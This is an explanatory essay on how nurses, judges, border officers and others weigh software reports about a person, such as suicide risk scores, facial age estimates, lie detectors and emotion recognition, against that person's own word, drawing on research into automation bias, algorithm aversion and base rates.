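# Trusting a machine's report about a person over the person's own word

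## What is at issue when a machine's report and a person's word conflict?

Hospitals, courts, border agencies, child protection services and websites use software that produces statements about particular people, such as that a patient is at high risk of suicide, that a defendant may not turn up in court, or that an asylum seeker is nineteen. Often the person's own account suggests otherwise, and somebody has to decide which of the two to act on.

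An invented case shows how such conflicts usually arise. A woman comes to a hospital clinic about her headaches. When she checks in, software analyzes her medical record, rates her at high risk of attempting suicide within a month, and displays a warning on the nurse's screen. The nurse asks how she has been, and she says she is well and has no thoughts of harming herself. The nurse has a few minutes to decide whether to send her on to her appointment or call a psychiatrist.

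The patient is the person the report is about. She knows things about herself that aren't in any record, may have reasons to withhold them, and is affected by the result. The nurse makes the decision and is responsible for it. The machine is the software. Its developers chose its data, and the hospital set the threshold for a warning.

A machine report is any software output about a particular person, such as a score, label, alert, estimate or summary. A person's own word, or testimony, is what they say about themselves or their situation and intend others to believe. Testimony that a clinic collects in a set form, such as a questionnaire or pain scale, is called a self-report.

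How people in the nurse's position decide is an empirical question, separate from how they should decide. Most nurses might follow the software and be wrong to do so, or ignore it even though it is right more often than patients. Another question is what the nurse owes the patient. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when a hearer, out of prejudice, gives a speaker less credibility than she deserves.

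### Five things a machine may report

Some software reports a person's present inner state, such as pain or distress. It compares filmed facial movements, such as lowered brows or tightened eyelids, with patterns from earlier videos labeled for pain. *Using AI to Detect Pain through Facial Expressions* (De Sario, Haider and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 such experiments. Four based their labels on the subjects' own reports, which researchers widely regard as the best measure of pain intensity, and nine used a score computed from facial movements. A system trained on those scores may read faces well and still be wrong about pain, for instance in a patient with Parkinson's disease whose face moves little. The same problem arises with emotions. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, quoted in Northeastern University's *‘Emotion detection’ AI is a $20 billion industry*, estimates that people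 make the expected expression only about 20 to 30 percent of the time.

Machine reports on honesty are based on a person's words, voice or bearing, and on earlier statements that researchers already knew to be true or false. In the lie-detection experiment *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants had AI advisers that were right about one, two or three transcripts out of five. Because a report on honesty concerns whether to believe the testimony itself, once the person deciding accepts that someone is lying, that person's further protests count for little.

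Machines usually report a future risk as a risk score, a number or grade computed from data about the person that expresses how likely some event is. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses one when someone calls to allege that a child is being neglected or mistreated. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the software uses county records on welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health to estimate, for each child, the probability that officials will place the child outside the home and the probability that another call will come in. The software converts these probabilities to a scale from 1 to 20 and displays the highest score. Placement and a further call are the outcome labels, the recorded facts that developers train a system to predict or test it against. Neither is the same as mistreatment; a placement, for example, is a decision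 by officials.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also separate diagnosis, where somebody could in principle know the answer now, from forecasting, where some uncertainty remains however good the method. The distinction matters for the woman in the clinic, because she described how she was that day, while the software estimated her risk over the coming month. Her case has a close real counterpart. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) tested a model in the neurology clinics of Vanderbilt University Medical Center that computes the 30-day risk of a suicide attempt from diagnoses, medications, past visits and demographic data. The warning appeared at a predicted risk of 2% or more, and the patients above that threshold averaged a little over 3%. Part of the apparent conflict comes from the words "high risk", since a patient can truthfully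 say that she is well and still belong to a group in which three people in a hundred will attempt suicide.

Age is a fact that a birth certificate would settle. Software is used when there is no certificate or nobody wants to ask for one. The Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026), a guide to the British government's plans for asylum seekers, explains that developers train such systems on photographs of people whose ages they know. Even the best systems are off by about two and a half years on average around the ages of 16 to 18, where the border agency most needs them. The guide adds that some people do not know their own age, so they may give the wrong one without lying.

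Lastly, software may report what the person said, in a transcript, a translation or a summary. The person's own speech or writing is both the evidence for the report and the standard for judging whether it is correct. Suppose a patient says that her pain has eased, but the summary in her file reads "no pain". The next doctor may think she is being inconsistent when she mentions the pain again.

### Deferring, weighing and not asking

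Deference means adopting the machine's report as one's own judgement when it conflicts with the person's word. A decider may instead treat the report as one piece of evidence among several. The Vanderbilt warning was built for that second use. It only prompted the clinician to assess the patient in person, and a clinician who acted on it had not yet chosen between the report and the patient's word. Walsh and colleagues randomly assigned 596 visits to one of two designs. A pop-up window that interrupted the clinician led to a decision to assess the patient in 121 of 289 visits (42%), compared with 12 of 307 (4%) for a warning in a side panel. Clinicians documented an assessment after only 63 of the 121 decisions that followed a pop-up.

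Someone weighs a machine's report against a person's word only if the person's answer could change what happens next. If the nurse would call the psychiatrist whatever her patient replied, she has deferred to the report, even though she asked.

Often nobody asks the person at all. Many American courts use the Public Safety Assessment when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. According to *How the PSA Works*, a page from the pretrial policy project APPR, it turns nine factors into scores for missing court, a new arrest and a new violent arrest. Under the Utah Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018), whoever fills it in takes the answers from the defendant's adult criminal history. A judge may hear a defendant's good reasons why he will appear this time, but they do not enter the score. The Allegheny score also draws on records and includes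 nothing the parents might say about the allegation.

A regulator can also rule out a person's word in advance. British law requires pornography sites to keep children out with "highly effective" age checks. *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* (2024), from the communications regulator Ofcom, lists facial age estimation among the methods that can meet that standard and self-declaration among those that cannot. Self-declaration is unreliable here because a child who wants to get in has an obvious motive to claim to be eighteen.

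Under present Home Office policy, officers at the border treat an undocumented person who claims to be a child as an adult only if two of them independently conclude that the person's appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" someone significantly over 18. Under plans for 2027 onwards, officers may also have a software estimate of the person's age in doubtful cases, but they would still make the decision. Officers already make mistakes without software. According to official figures cited by POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 17% of the people first classed as adults between July and December 2025 later proved to be children.

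In *Classified Before Heard*, Jha (2026) objects less to the age estimate itself than to its timing. It would come at the first decision, before officials consider the asylum claim and usually before the young person has seen a lawyer. Someone classed as an adult goes to adult accommodation and may face detention. They also lose the more generous benefit of the doubt that children receive when officials judge their credibility. If the estimate wrongly classes a child as an adult, officials will therefore give less credit to everything the child says afterwards, including things unrelated to age.

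### Errors, and the words for them

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output despite available evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025), like most writers on the subject, call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. The nurse commits an error of commission if she calls the psychiatrist because of a warning when the file in front of her shows that the software counted an accidental overdose as a suicide attempt. She commits an error of omission if, because no warning appears, she disregards a patient who says he would rather not wake up tomorrow. Researchers have studied workload, time pressure and the difficulty of checking an output, among other possible causes.

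Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject an algorithm's output in favour of human judgement even where the algorithm is more accurate, often after seeing it make a mistake. An override is any decision by the human in charge that departs from the machine's recommendation, and it may be wise or foolish. Deference is also a neutral term, since a decider may defer to a report that is right. Institutions can make overrides harder. In Allegheny County, a placement score of 18 or more triggers a "mandatory" investigation, and a call worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case.

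A false positive is a person the software wrongly flags, and a false negative is a person it wrongly passes over. The number of each depends heavily on the base rate, the share of people in the group who have the trait or outcome in question. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies. In those that followed groups of people and recorded hospital treatment for self-harm, the algorithms typically flagged 46% of the people who later harmed themselves and correctly passed over 95% of those who did not. The table applies these two rates to 100 people who have just left hospital after treatment for self-harm, about 16 of whom will need such treatment again within a year.

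| | Self-harm within a year | No self-harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 7 | 4 (false positives) | 11 |
| Not flagged | 9 (false negatives) | 80 | 89 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The software is right about 87 people in 100, but a rule of flagging nobody would be right about 84. Seven of its eleven warnings are correct, and it misses more than half of the people it should flag. For suicide, the base rate among the same patients is lower, at about 2% a year. Software of similar quality then flags about six people in 100, one of whom will die by suicide. Some studies raise the base rate to 50% by choosing half their subjects from people known to have harmed themselves, and about nine warnings in ten would then be correct. Spittal and colleagues warn that this design may explain the high success rates in parts of the literature.

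The harm done by an error in age estimation depends on what the person claimed. The Home Office counts it as a false positive when software judges a child to be over 18. On a pornography site, that error admits a fifteen-year-old who falsely claimed to be an adult, while at the border it counts against a fifteen-year-old who truthfully claimed to be a child.

### What researchers have measured

The table does not record what the hundred people said. To decide whether to believe a flagged patient who denies any intention of harming herself, the nurse would need to know how often people who later harm themselves deny that intention beforehand, and how often people who do not harm themselves deny it. Accuracy studies seldom record this, and few experiments set a machine's report directly against a person's testimony.

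Most experiments measure whether the person deciding follows the machine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, uses a common measure of automation bias, the rate at which people give up a correct judgement of their own after seeing a wrong output. In that study, the judgement is an expert's reading of an image, and no patient's account is involved. Other experiments compare the machine with a second professional. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, by Bruun, White and colleagues, clinicians reading written cases gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from another clinician. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, members of the public gave lower ratings to a radiologist who recommended less testing than the AI did,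 but on average not to one who recommended more.

Lie-detection experiments come closer, because participants judge the disputed statement itself. But the usual measure is still how far participants' own ratings depart from the machine's score, as in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025).

Evidence of automation bias is broad. Romeo and Conti's review alone covers 35 studies with 19,774 participants, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds signs of the bias in AI-assisted medical diagnosis, though its strength appears to vary by task, interface and accountability. Applying this evidence to a nurse who doubts her patient requires a further inference, because a doctor who gives up her own reading of a scan for the machine's is doubting herself, and she may be slower or quicker to doubt someone else.

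Field data contain no disagreement to count when officials never asked the person. Even when they did, officials' agreement with the score is hard to interpret. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that many studies equate following a recommendation with trusting it, although a call worker may believe a high score and still close the case because investigators visited the family recently.

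## When does the machine know better than the person?

Researchers compared formulas with human judgement long before anyone wrote software to detect lies or pain. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess tried to predict which prisoners in Illinois would break parole. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes how he gave each man one point for every favourable fact out of 21, such as his age, his offence and whether he had ever held a job. Burgess then compared this score with the predictions of two prison psychiatrists, who could answer "uncertain", whereas the score gave a prediction for every man. Predictions that a man would keep parole were right 86% of the time for the score, and 85% and 80% of the time for the psychiatrists. Predictions that a man would break parole were right 51% of the time for the score, and 30% and 51% of the time for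 the psychiatrists.

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether experts or statistical rules generally make better predictions. By clinical prediction he meant an expert's own judgment of the facts of a case, while statistical prediction applies a fixed rule derived from how similar past cases turned out. According to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, a paper on forensic science, Meehl reviewed twenty forecasting studies and found that the rules consistently did better, and many clinical psychologists were hostile to his conclusion.

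Later reviews support him. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and substantially worse in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. Experts did relatively badly when their information included an interview, which is usually where they hear the person's own word. They may have believed untrue statements or given true ones too much weight.

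Recht argues that the way the contest is set up almost guarantees this result. Suppose that 100 patients have identical records and three of them will attempt suicide. A forecaster who sees only the records has to give all 100 the same probability, *p*. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, averages (1 − *p*)² for each patient who makes an attempt and *p*² for each who does not, and a lower score is better. Here the score is 0.03(1 − *p*)² + 0.97*p*², which is smallest when *p* is 0.03, the true share. A rule that counts past cases estimates that share directly. An expert with the same records can hardly improve on it, as long as the future resembles the past and forecasts are judged only by their average score.

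Meehl knew that an expert may notice something the formula leaves out. In his example, a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will rightly ignore the 90%. But Meehl argued that experts also see exceptions where there are none, so somebody should count how often they are right when they claim one.

Formulas also outperform people less consistently than the averages suggest. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems because the accuracy decays, whereas hospitals may use the same risk formula for decades. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* criticizes the general reviews for mixing medicine with fields such as finance and education. In its own sample of medical studies, the rules were rarely superior to doctors. In 2018 a paper in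 *Science Advances* reported that untrained people predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score. Other researchers replied that people did worse than the software when they weren't told after each case whether they had been right. Scientific American reported that the first team contested the reply.

All these contests compare a formula with an expert, so they give the nurse in the clinic a reason to trust the software over her own impression of the patient. To trust it over the patient's own word, she needs evidence about how well patients know themselves and how openly they speak.

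### What people cannot or will not say

The classic evidence on self-knowledge is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one demonstration, shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all rejected the idea when the experimenters suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour with the same plausible theories an onlooker would use.

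The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel extends the doubt to present experience in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008). In his example, his wife tells him that he seems angry about having to do the dishes. He searches himself honestly and finds no anger, but he says she is right, because she reads his face better than he reads his mind. The example supports face-reading software less than it might seem to, because his wife also knows him and the history of their quarrel over the dishes, which a camera doesn't record.

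Memory also introduces errors. Lalumera (2025) points out in *Ameliorating Epistemic Injustice with Digital Health Technologies* that a clinician who asks how someone has slept or felt over the past month gets a reconstruction, which the person's mood that day may affect. A phone that logs movement and messages does not depend on recall. Lalumera imagines a professor who suspects that she has attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, but whose psychiatrist does not believe her because she seems too successful to be ill. Years later an app records bouts of impulsive spending and long unproductive spells, and she gets her diagnosis. The app's data support the patient's account and show that the doctor was wrong. The case is fictional, however, and Lalumera describes the technology as more of a promise than a reliable instrument.

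People also withhold things they know. Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats*, surveyed two groups of American adults online, 4,510 people in all, about depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse and sexual assault. Among those who had experienced at least one of these, 47.5% in the first group and 40.0% in the second had at some time avoided telling a clinician. For suicidal thoughts alone, the figures were about 38% and 37%. Embarrassment was the most common reason, and more than half did not want the information in their medical record. Patients who know that software uses their records to calculate a risk score have another reason to say nothing. An earlier paper from the same survey, *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* (2018), found that most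 respondents had also withheld more ordinary facts, especially when they disagreed with the clinician's advice.

Software can sometimes infer what people haven't said about themselves from records of their behavior. The best-known demonstration is *Computer-Based Personality Judgments Are More Accurate Than Those Made by Humans* (2015), by Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell. Volunteers filled in a 100-question personality test. The researchers trained software to predict the results from the pages the volunteers had "liked" on Facebook, and asked friends to rate the volunteers on a short questionnaire. The software's predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with 0.49 for the friends' ratings. With ten likes, the software did better than an average colleague, and with 300, better than an average spouse.

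Later results have been weaker. Danny Azucar, Davide Marengo and Michele Settanni pooled studies of this kind in 2018 and found average correlations between 0.29 and 0.40, depending on the trait. In 2024 Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz gave Facebook users' status updates to the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without training them for the task, and found an average correlation of 0.29. Predictions at that level are somewhat informative about a large group but tell us very little about any one member. In the 2015 experiment, the software was more accurate than the volunteers' friends, but it could not have been more accurate than the volunteers themselves, because their own answers were the standard of accuracy.

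### What the person can add

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know facts about their own past that observers do not, know what they are sensing and attending to, and know their feelings and plans better than others do. The shoppers knew which pair of stockings they had chosen, even though they were wrong about why.

The person is also usually the source of news about a broken leg. The woman in the clinic may know that she started treatment last week, that her sister has moved in with her, or that the overdose in her file was an accident. None of this reaches the software until somebody enters it, and some of it never will. But Meehl's demand applies to her as much as to any expert, so it matters how often people are right when they say a prediction does not fit them.

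A few studies have tested how well people assess their own risk. *The Utility of Patients' Self-Perceptions of Violence Risk* describes interviews with 86 psychiatric inpatients at high risk of violence. After discussing their lives, tempers and past fights, the interviewer asked each patient how concerned a therapist should be, from 0 to 5, that the patient might become violent in the next two months. The researchers also rated the patients with two short risk assessment tools. They compared the three methods by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who became violent had a higher rating than a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For serious violence, the AUC was 0.74 for the patients' own ratings and 0.66 and 0.59 for the tools. Adding the self-ratings improved the tools' predictions, but the self-ratings predicted just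 as well without the tools.

The researchers could follow up only 63 of the patients, and ten of these had been seriously violent, so the differences may be due to chance. The patients also had little to lose by being frank. Nobody has tested whether they would answer the same way if a high number meant a longer stay in hospital.

In *Risk assessment by client and case manager for shared decision making* (van den Brink, Troquete and colleagues, 2015), about 200 Dutch outpatients, most with a history of violent or sexual offences, identified the main factors that put them at risk of getting into trouble again. Their case managers did the same independently. The answers had consequences because they went into treatment plans. Their answers agreed little better than chance, and when a case manager named a factor as critical, the client named it too only 28% of the time. Yet the best prediction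 of new incidents (AUC 0.70) combined the case manager's estimate of risk with the client's own appraisal, which was useful partly because it differed.

Neither study involved modern software. *Prediction of Suicide Attempts Using Clinician Assessment* (Nock, Millner and colleagues, 2022) compared all three sources in the emergency department of Massachusetts General Hospital. Patients who came in with psychiatric problems filled in a questionnaire on a tablet, clinicians estimated the likelihood of a suicide attempt, and software computed a risk score from medical records. About 13% of the patients attempted suicide within a month and 22% within six months. The table gives the AUC for each source.

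| Source of the prediction | Within 1 month | Within 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's assessment | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Medical records | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Patient's answers | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Patient's answers and records | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The patients' answers did best of the single sources, clearly so at six months. But the patients answered between 67 and 97 questions, on topics such as past symptoms, family history and traumatic events, and took two reaction-time tests, and software combined the results. This is very different from a nurse asking one question and believing the answer. Meehl had insisted on separating the kind of data from the way of combining them, and here the patient was the best single source of data, while a formula combined them.

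Goklish, Haroz and colleagues, in *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification* (2026), studied a situation closer to the nurse's and found the opposite. Staff in the emergency department of an Indian Health Service hospital in the United States asked patients four short questions about wishing to die, suicidal thoughts and past attempts. Over 26,896 visits, patients' answers identified 18% of the visits that were followed by a suicide attempt or suicide within 90 days. A model that used medical records identified 78% when the researchers set it to flag about a quarter of all visits. None of the patients who died by suicide had given a positive answer in the 90 days before they died.

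The model caught most of the visits that were followed by a suicide attempt or death, while the patients' answers missed most of them, but the model also flagged many people who were not in danger. An attempt or death followed only 0.4% of visits, and at that base rate 1.2% of the model's flags were correct, compared with 2.2% of the positive answers to the questions. The two hospitals differed in their patients, the length of their questions, how they asked them, and what the researchers counted as a suicide attempt.

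### What the software learned to predict

Developers often want to predict something they cannot observe directly, such as an emotion or a danger, and use an outcome label in its place. They adjust the software until its outputs match the labels in past cases. They then test it on other cases with the same kind of label, and a result of 90% means that the output matched the label nine times in ten. If the labels are consistently wrong in some way, the software reproduces the mistake, which counts as a success in the test. Later a nurse or a judge reads the output as a statement about the emotion or the danger itself.

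When the labels are self-reports, as in the personality research, the software's results cannot show that self-reports are generally wrong. A volunteer who wrongly thinks himself generous is labelled generous, so a correct rating from the software would be scored as an error. The software could still be more accurate than one careless questionnaire, because it has learned from thousands of careful ones, but showing this requires a third source of evidence. Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell looked for one, and found that the software's ratings predicted some facts about the volunteers' lives better than the volunteers' own personality scores did. Most of those facts, such as health and drug use, also came from questionnaires. Systems that infer mood from phone sensors depend on self-reports too, since, as Lalumera explains, they combine the sensor data with what users report about themselves.

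Facial emotion recognition usually relies on the judgement of observers. For AffectNet, a widely used collection published in 2017, Ali Mollahosseini, Behzad Hasani and Mohammad Mahoor searched the web for pictures using emotion words in six languages and gathered about a million faces. Twelve annotators then labelled roughly 450,000 of them with terms such as "angry" or "happy". Nobody asked the people in the pictures what they had felt. When two annotators labelled the same picture, they agreed about 61% of the time. Software trained on these labels learns to predict how an annotator would label a face.

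People's facial expressions often don't match what they feel. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed research on how reliably an emotion produces the expected expression, how specific the expression is to that emotion, and whether the pattern holds across cultures and situations. They found that adults usually did not scowl when angry, and sometimes scowled when they were concentrating or had a stomach ache. In 2021, Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols pooled studies of six basic emotions and found that the full expected expression accompanied the emotion in about 13% of cases, or 23% when they also counted partial expressions. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 cites the same weaknesses in reliability, specificity and generality among its reasons for banning emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for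 medical and safety uses.

Software can score well on a test and still often be wrong about what a person feels. Suppose that annotators correctly judge whether someone is angry in 60% of pictures, and that the software agrees with the annotators in 90%. If its disagreements with them are unrelated to who is really angry, the software is right about anger in 58% of pictures (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). Its developers can still truthfully report a score of 90%. When an employee says "I'm not angry" and the software labels her "angry", the label is a prediction of how strangers would judge her face.

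Developers could instead use people's own accounts of their emotions as labels. Software trained this way might help with patients who cannot speak. But using it to contradict someone who can speak would mean trusting the accounts of other people whose faces moved in a similar way over her own.

Software trained on official records learns to predict what officials do or write down, such as removing a child or arresting a suspect. Hospital records have the same limitation, which may explain part of the conflict between the two suicide studies. Goklish and colleagues counted attempts that hospital staff had recorded, and took deaths from the tribe's own register. They therefore missed any attempt that a patient survived and never mentioned, which favours a model built on records. Nock and colleagues also counted attempts that patients reported in follow-up surveys. Someone who concealed suicidal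 thoughts at the hospital and a later attempt could then appear to be an honest patient who had come to no harm, which favours self-report. Neither study could detect attempts that were neither recorded nor reported by patients.

### How much a denial is worth

Even with trustworthy labels, the nurse has to combine the machine's report with the person's answer. A lie detector provides convenient figures because each statement is either true or false. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) built one for an experiment on accusations in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*. They asked people to write one true and one false statement about their plans for the next weekend, with a bonus of £2 if a reader later believed the lie. They collected 1,536 usable statements, half of them false. They trained a language model on four fifths of these, tested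 it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every statement had been tested. The classifier flagged 80.78% of the lies, but it also wrongly flagged 47.06% of the true statements.

Among 1,000 statements of which 500 are lies, the classifier would flag about 404 lies and 235 truths, so a flagged statement would have a 63% chance of being a lie. Most people presumably lie to a nurse or a border officer less than half the time. If only 100 of the 1,000 statements were lies, the classifier would flag about 81 lies and 424 truths, and a flagged statement would have a 16% chance of being a lie.

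Now suppose that somebody tells the speakers they were flagged as lying. The rates in this example are invented. All the truth-tellers deny lying, and so do 95% of the liars. That person then asks them for a detail that someone could check, such as the name of the friend they plan to visit. Among the truth-tellers, 60% can supply one that proves true, compared with 15% of the liars.

| At a base rate of 10% | Liars | Truth-tellers | Chance of a lie |
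|---|---|---|---|
| All statements | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Flagged | 81 | 424 | 16% |
| Flagged, and the speaker denies lying | 77 | 424 | 15.3% |
| The speaker also supplies a checkable detail | 12 | 254 | 4.3% |
| The speaker denies lying but has no such detail | 65 | 169 | 28% |

*The percentages come from the figures before rounding.*

The denial hardly changes the odds of a lie, because liars deny 95% of the time and truth-tellers always do. Liars provide the detail 15% of the time and truth-tellers 60%, a ratio of one to four, so hearing it cuts the odds of a lie to a quarter. A nurse or officer who hears only "I'm telling the truth" has learned almost nothing, however sincerely the person says it. They can learn more by asking for something a liar would find hard to provide, and then checking it.

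Lie-detection researchers Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and Ronald Fisher have found a difference in this direction, with truth-tellers offering more details that an investigator could verify. But in the invented example, 40% of the honest speakers have no such details to give. Someone who fled a country without papers, or who was at home alone, may have none through no fault of their own. Even in the last row of the table, nearly three in four speakers are telling the truth.

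Real figures for suicide risk show how little a bare "no" can change an estimate. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies that recorded whether people had earlier expressed suicidal thoughts. About 60% of those who later died by suicide had not. Outside psychiatric care, 78% of those who died by suicide had not expressed such thoughts, compared with 96% of the people who did not die by suicide. Many of the 78% may have had no such thoughts at the time, since some studies followed people for years, and some may never have been asked. In the hospital that Goklish and colleagues studied, staff did ask, and the answers were negative at 82% of the visits that came before an attempt or death and at 97% of the others. The warning about the woman in the neurology clinic meant a risk of about 3%. If either pair of rates held for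 her, her denial would lower that risk to roughly 2.5%.

How far a denial can be trusted depends partly on how the question was worded. In *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, 332 people answered no when researchers asked whether they had ever seriously thought about killing themselves. Given a list of more specific thoughts, 46 of them acknowledged having thought "I should kill myself" or "maybe I should". They may have understood "seriously" differently from the researchers rather than lied. When a nurse asks about particular thoughts and recent events, the answers better distinguish people who have had suicidal thoughts from people who haven't, so the nurse has more reason to give them weight when they contradict the machine's report.

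All of these calculations multiply the evidence from the machine by the evidence from the person. This is valid only if the two are independent once we know whether the person is lying. Flagged liars must be as likely to supply a checkable detail as cleared liars, and the same must hold for truth-tellers. A text classifier could easily break this condition by flagging statements because they are vague. It would then flag the honest speakers who have few details to offer. If only 30% of them could supply a checkable detail, rather than 60%, while the rate for flagged liars stayed at 15%, the chance that a flagged person who supplied one was lying would be 8.3% instead of 4.3%.

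The model that Goklish and colleagues tested on hospital data already used patients' earlier screening answers and any suicidal thoughts in their records. At its stricter setting, 3.5% of its flags were correct, compared with 2.2% of positive answers to the four questions. If the two warnings were independent, we would expect about 18% of the patients picked out by both to attempt or die by suicide. The actual figure was 5.0%, so much of the information in the two warnings overlapped.

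Double counting can also give too much weight to the patient's word. If a risk score already includes her answer that she has no suicidal thoughts, a nurse who hears that answer again and lowers the risk because of it has counted it twice. To tell whether the patient is adding new information, the nurse needs to know what went into the score. A fact from the past week, or an explanation of an entry that the software misread, will usually be new.

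## What makes people side with the machine?

Few nurses would do this arithmetic while a patient waits. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied what people do instead, beginning with pilots and their cockpit computers.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested 80 students on a simple flight simulator. The students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, and pressed buttons whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a point on the map. Half of them also had an automated aid that displayed a message when they needed to respond. The researchers told these students that the aid sometimes failed but that the gauges and the map never did. Out of 100 events, the aid displayed nothing at six that required a response, and at six others it displayed an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted.

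Students with an automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its false prompts. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the results for all 100 events.

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Aid correct (88 events) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid displayed nothing (6 events) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
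| Aid gave a false prompt (6 events) | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

*Students without the aid saw no false prompts, so they had none to follow.*

The aid caused students to make some errors, but they still did better with it overall. They gained about 11 correct responses where it was right and lost about six where it failed. If they had behaved the same way with an aid that failed in about 20 of 100 events, they would have done no better with it than without it. The lie detector described earlier has a far higher failure rate, having wrongly flagged 47% of true statements.

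Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight in which nearly all of them shut down an engine because of a false fire warning. They could have checked five other signs of fire, and they said afterwards that the warning alone did not justify a shutdown. Mosier, Skitka and Heers also found that pilots, when explaining their decisions, tended to remember signs they had expected to see but that had not been there. A nurse or an officer who sincerely reports having checked the facts may be misremembering in the same way.

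In medicine, Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt pooled earlier studies in 2012 and found that wrong advice from software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions, supposedly from an AI system, about how to grade mammograms. The least experienced graded about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, compared with 82% and 46% for the most experienced.

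Romeo and Conti's 2025 review confirms that such errors also occur with recent AI systems. But people don't always follow the machine. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. This could happen if people sometimes follow the machine when it is wrong and sometimes reject it when it is right.

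### When people refuse the machine's advice

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 people. In the first, participants read business students' application files and predicted how well each student had done. A statistical model used the same data and predicted more accurately. Some participants first watched the model make 15 predictions and learned the true result each time. Others made 15 predictions themselves, did both, or skipped this stage. All then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than they did.

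Other researchers often cite this as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general. But Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that participants with no experience of the model chose it more often than they chose themselves.

In most of Logg and colleagues' experiments, participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise the estimate. To measure how much weight participants gave the advice, the researchers divided the size of the revision by the gap between the first estimate and the advice. Suppose someone guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 140 pounds, sees advice of 163 pounds and changes the guess to 150. The guess has moved 10 of the 23 pounds toward the advice, so the weight is 10/23, or 0.43.

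When Logg and colleagues had participants judge a person from a photograph, participants gave advice an average weight of 0.45 if it was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 if it was attributed to other people. Both descriptions were true, since the algorithm averaged other people's guesses. In another experiment, participants predicted how attractive, funny and enjoyable a stranger would find a potential date, and the weights were 0.38 for the algorithm and 0.26 for other people. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to forecast this last result, and on average they expected participants to give more weight to the advice from people.

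Participants in Logg's experiments preferred the algorithm less strongly when the alternative was their own estimate rather than another person's. National security professionals who regularly make forecasts gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. A nurse who has formed her own impression of a patient may likewise resist the software. If she has only the patient's word to compare with the software's report, her choice is closer to one between an algorithm and another person, so she may be more inclined to trust the software. But Logg's human advisers were anonymous and had nothing to gain or lose, unlike a patient speaking about herself.

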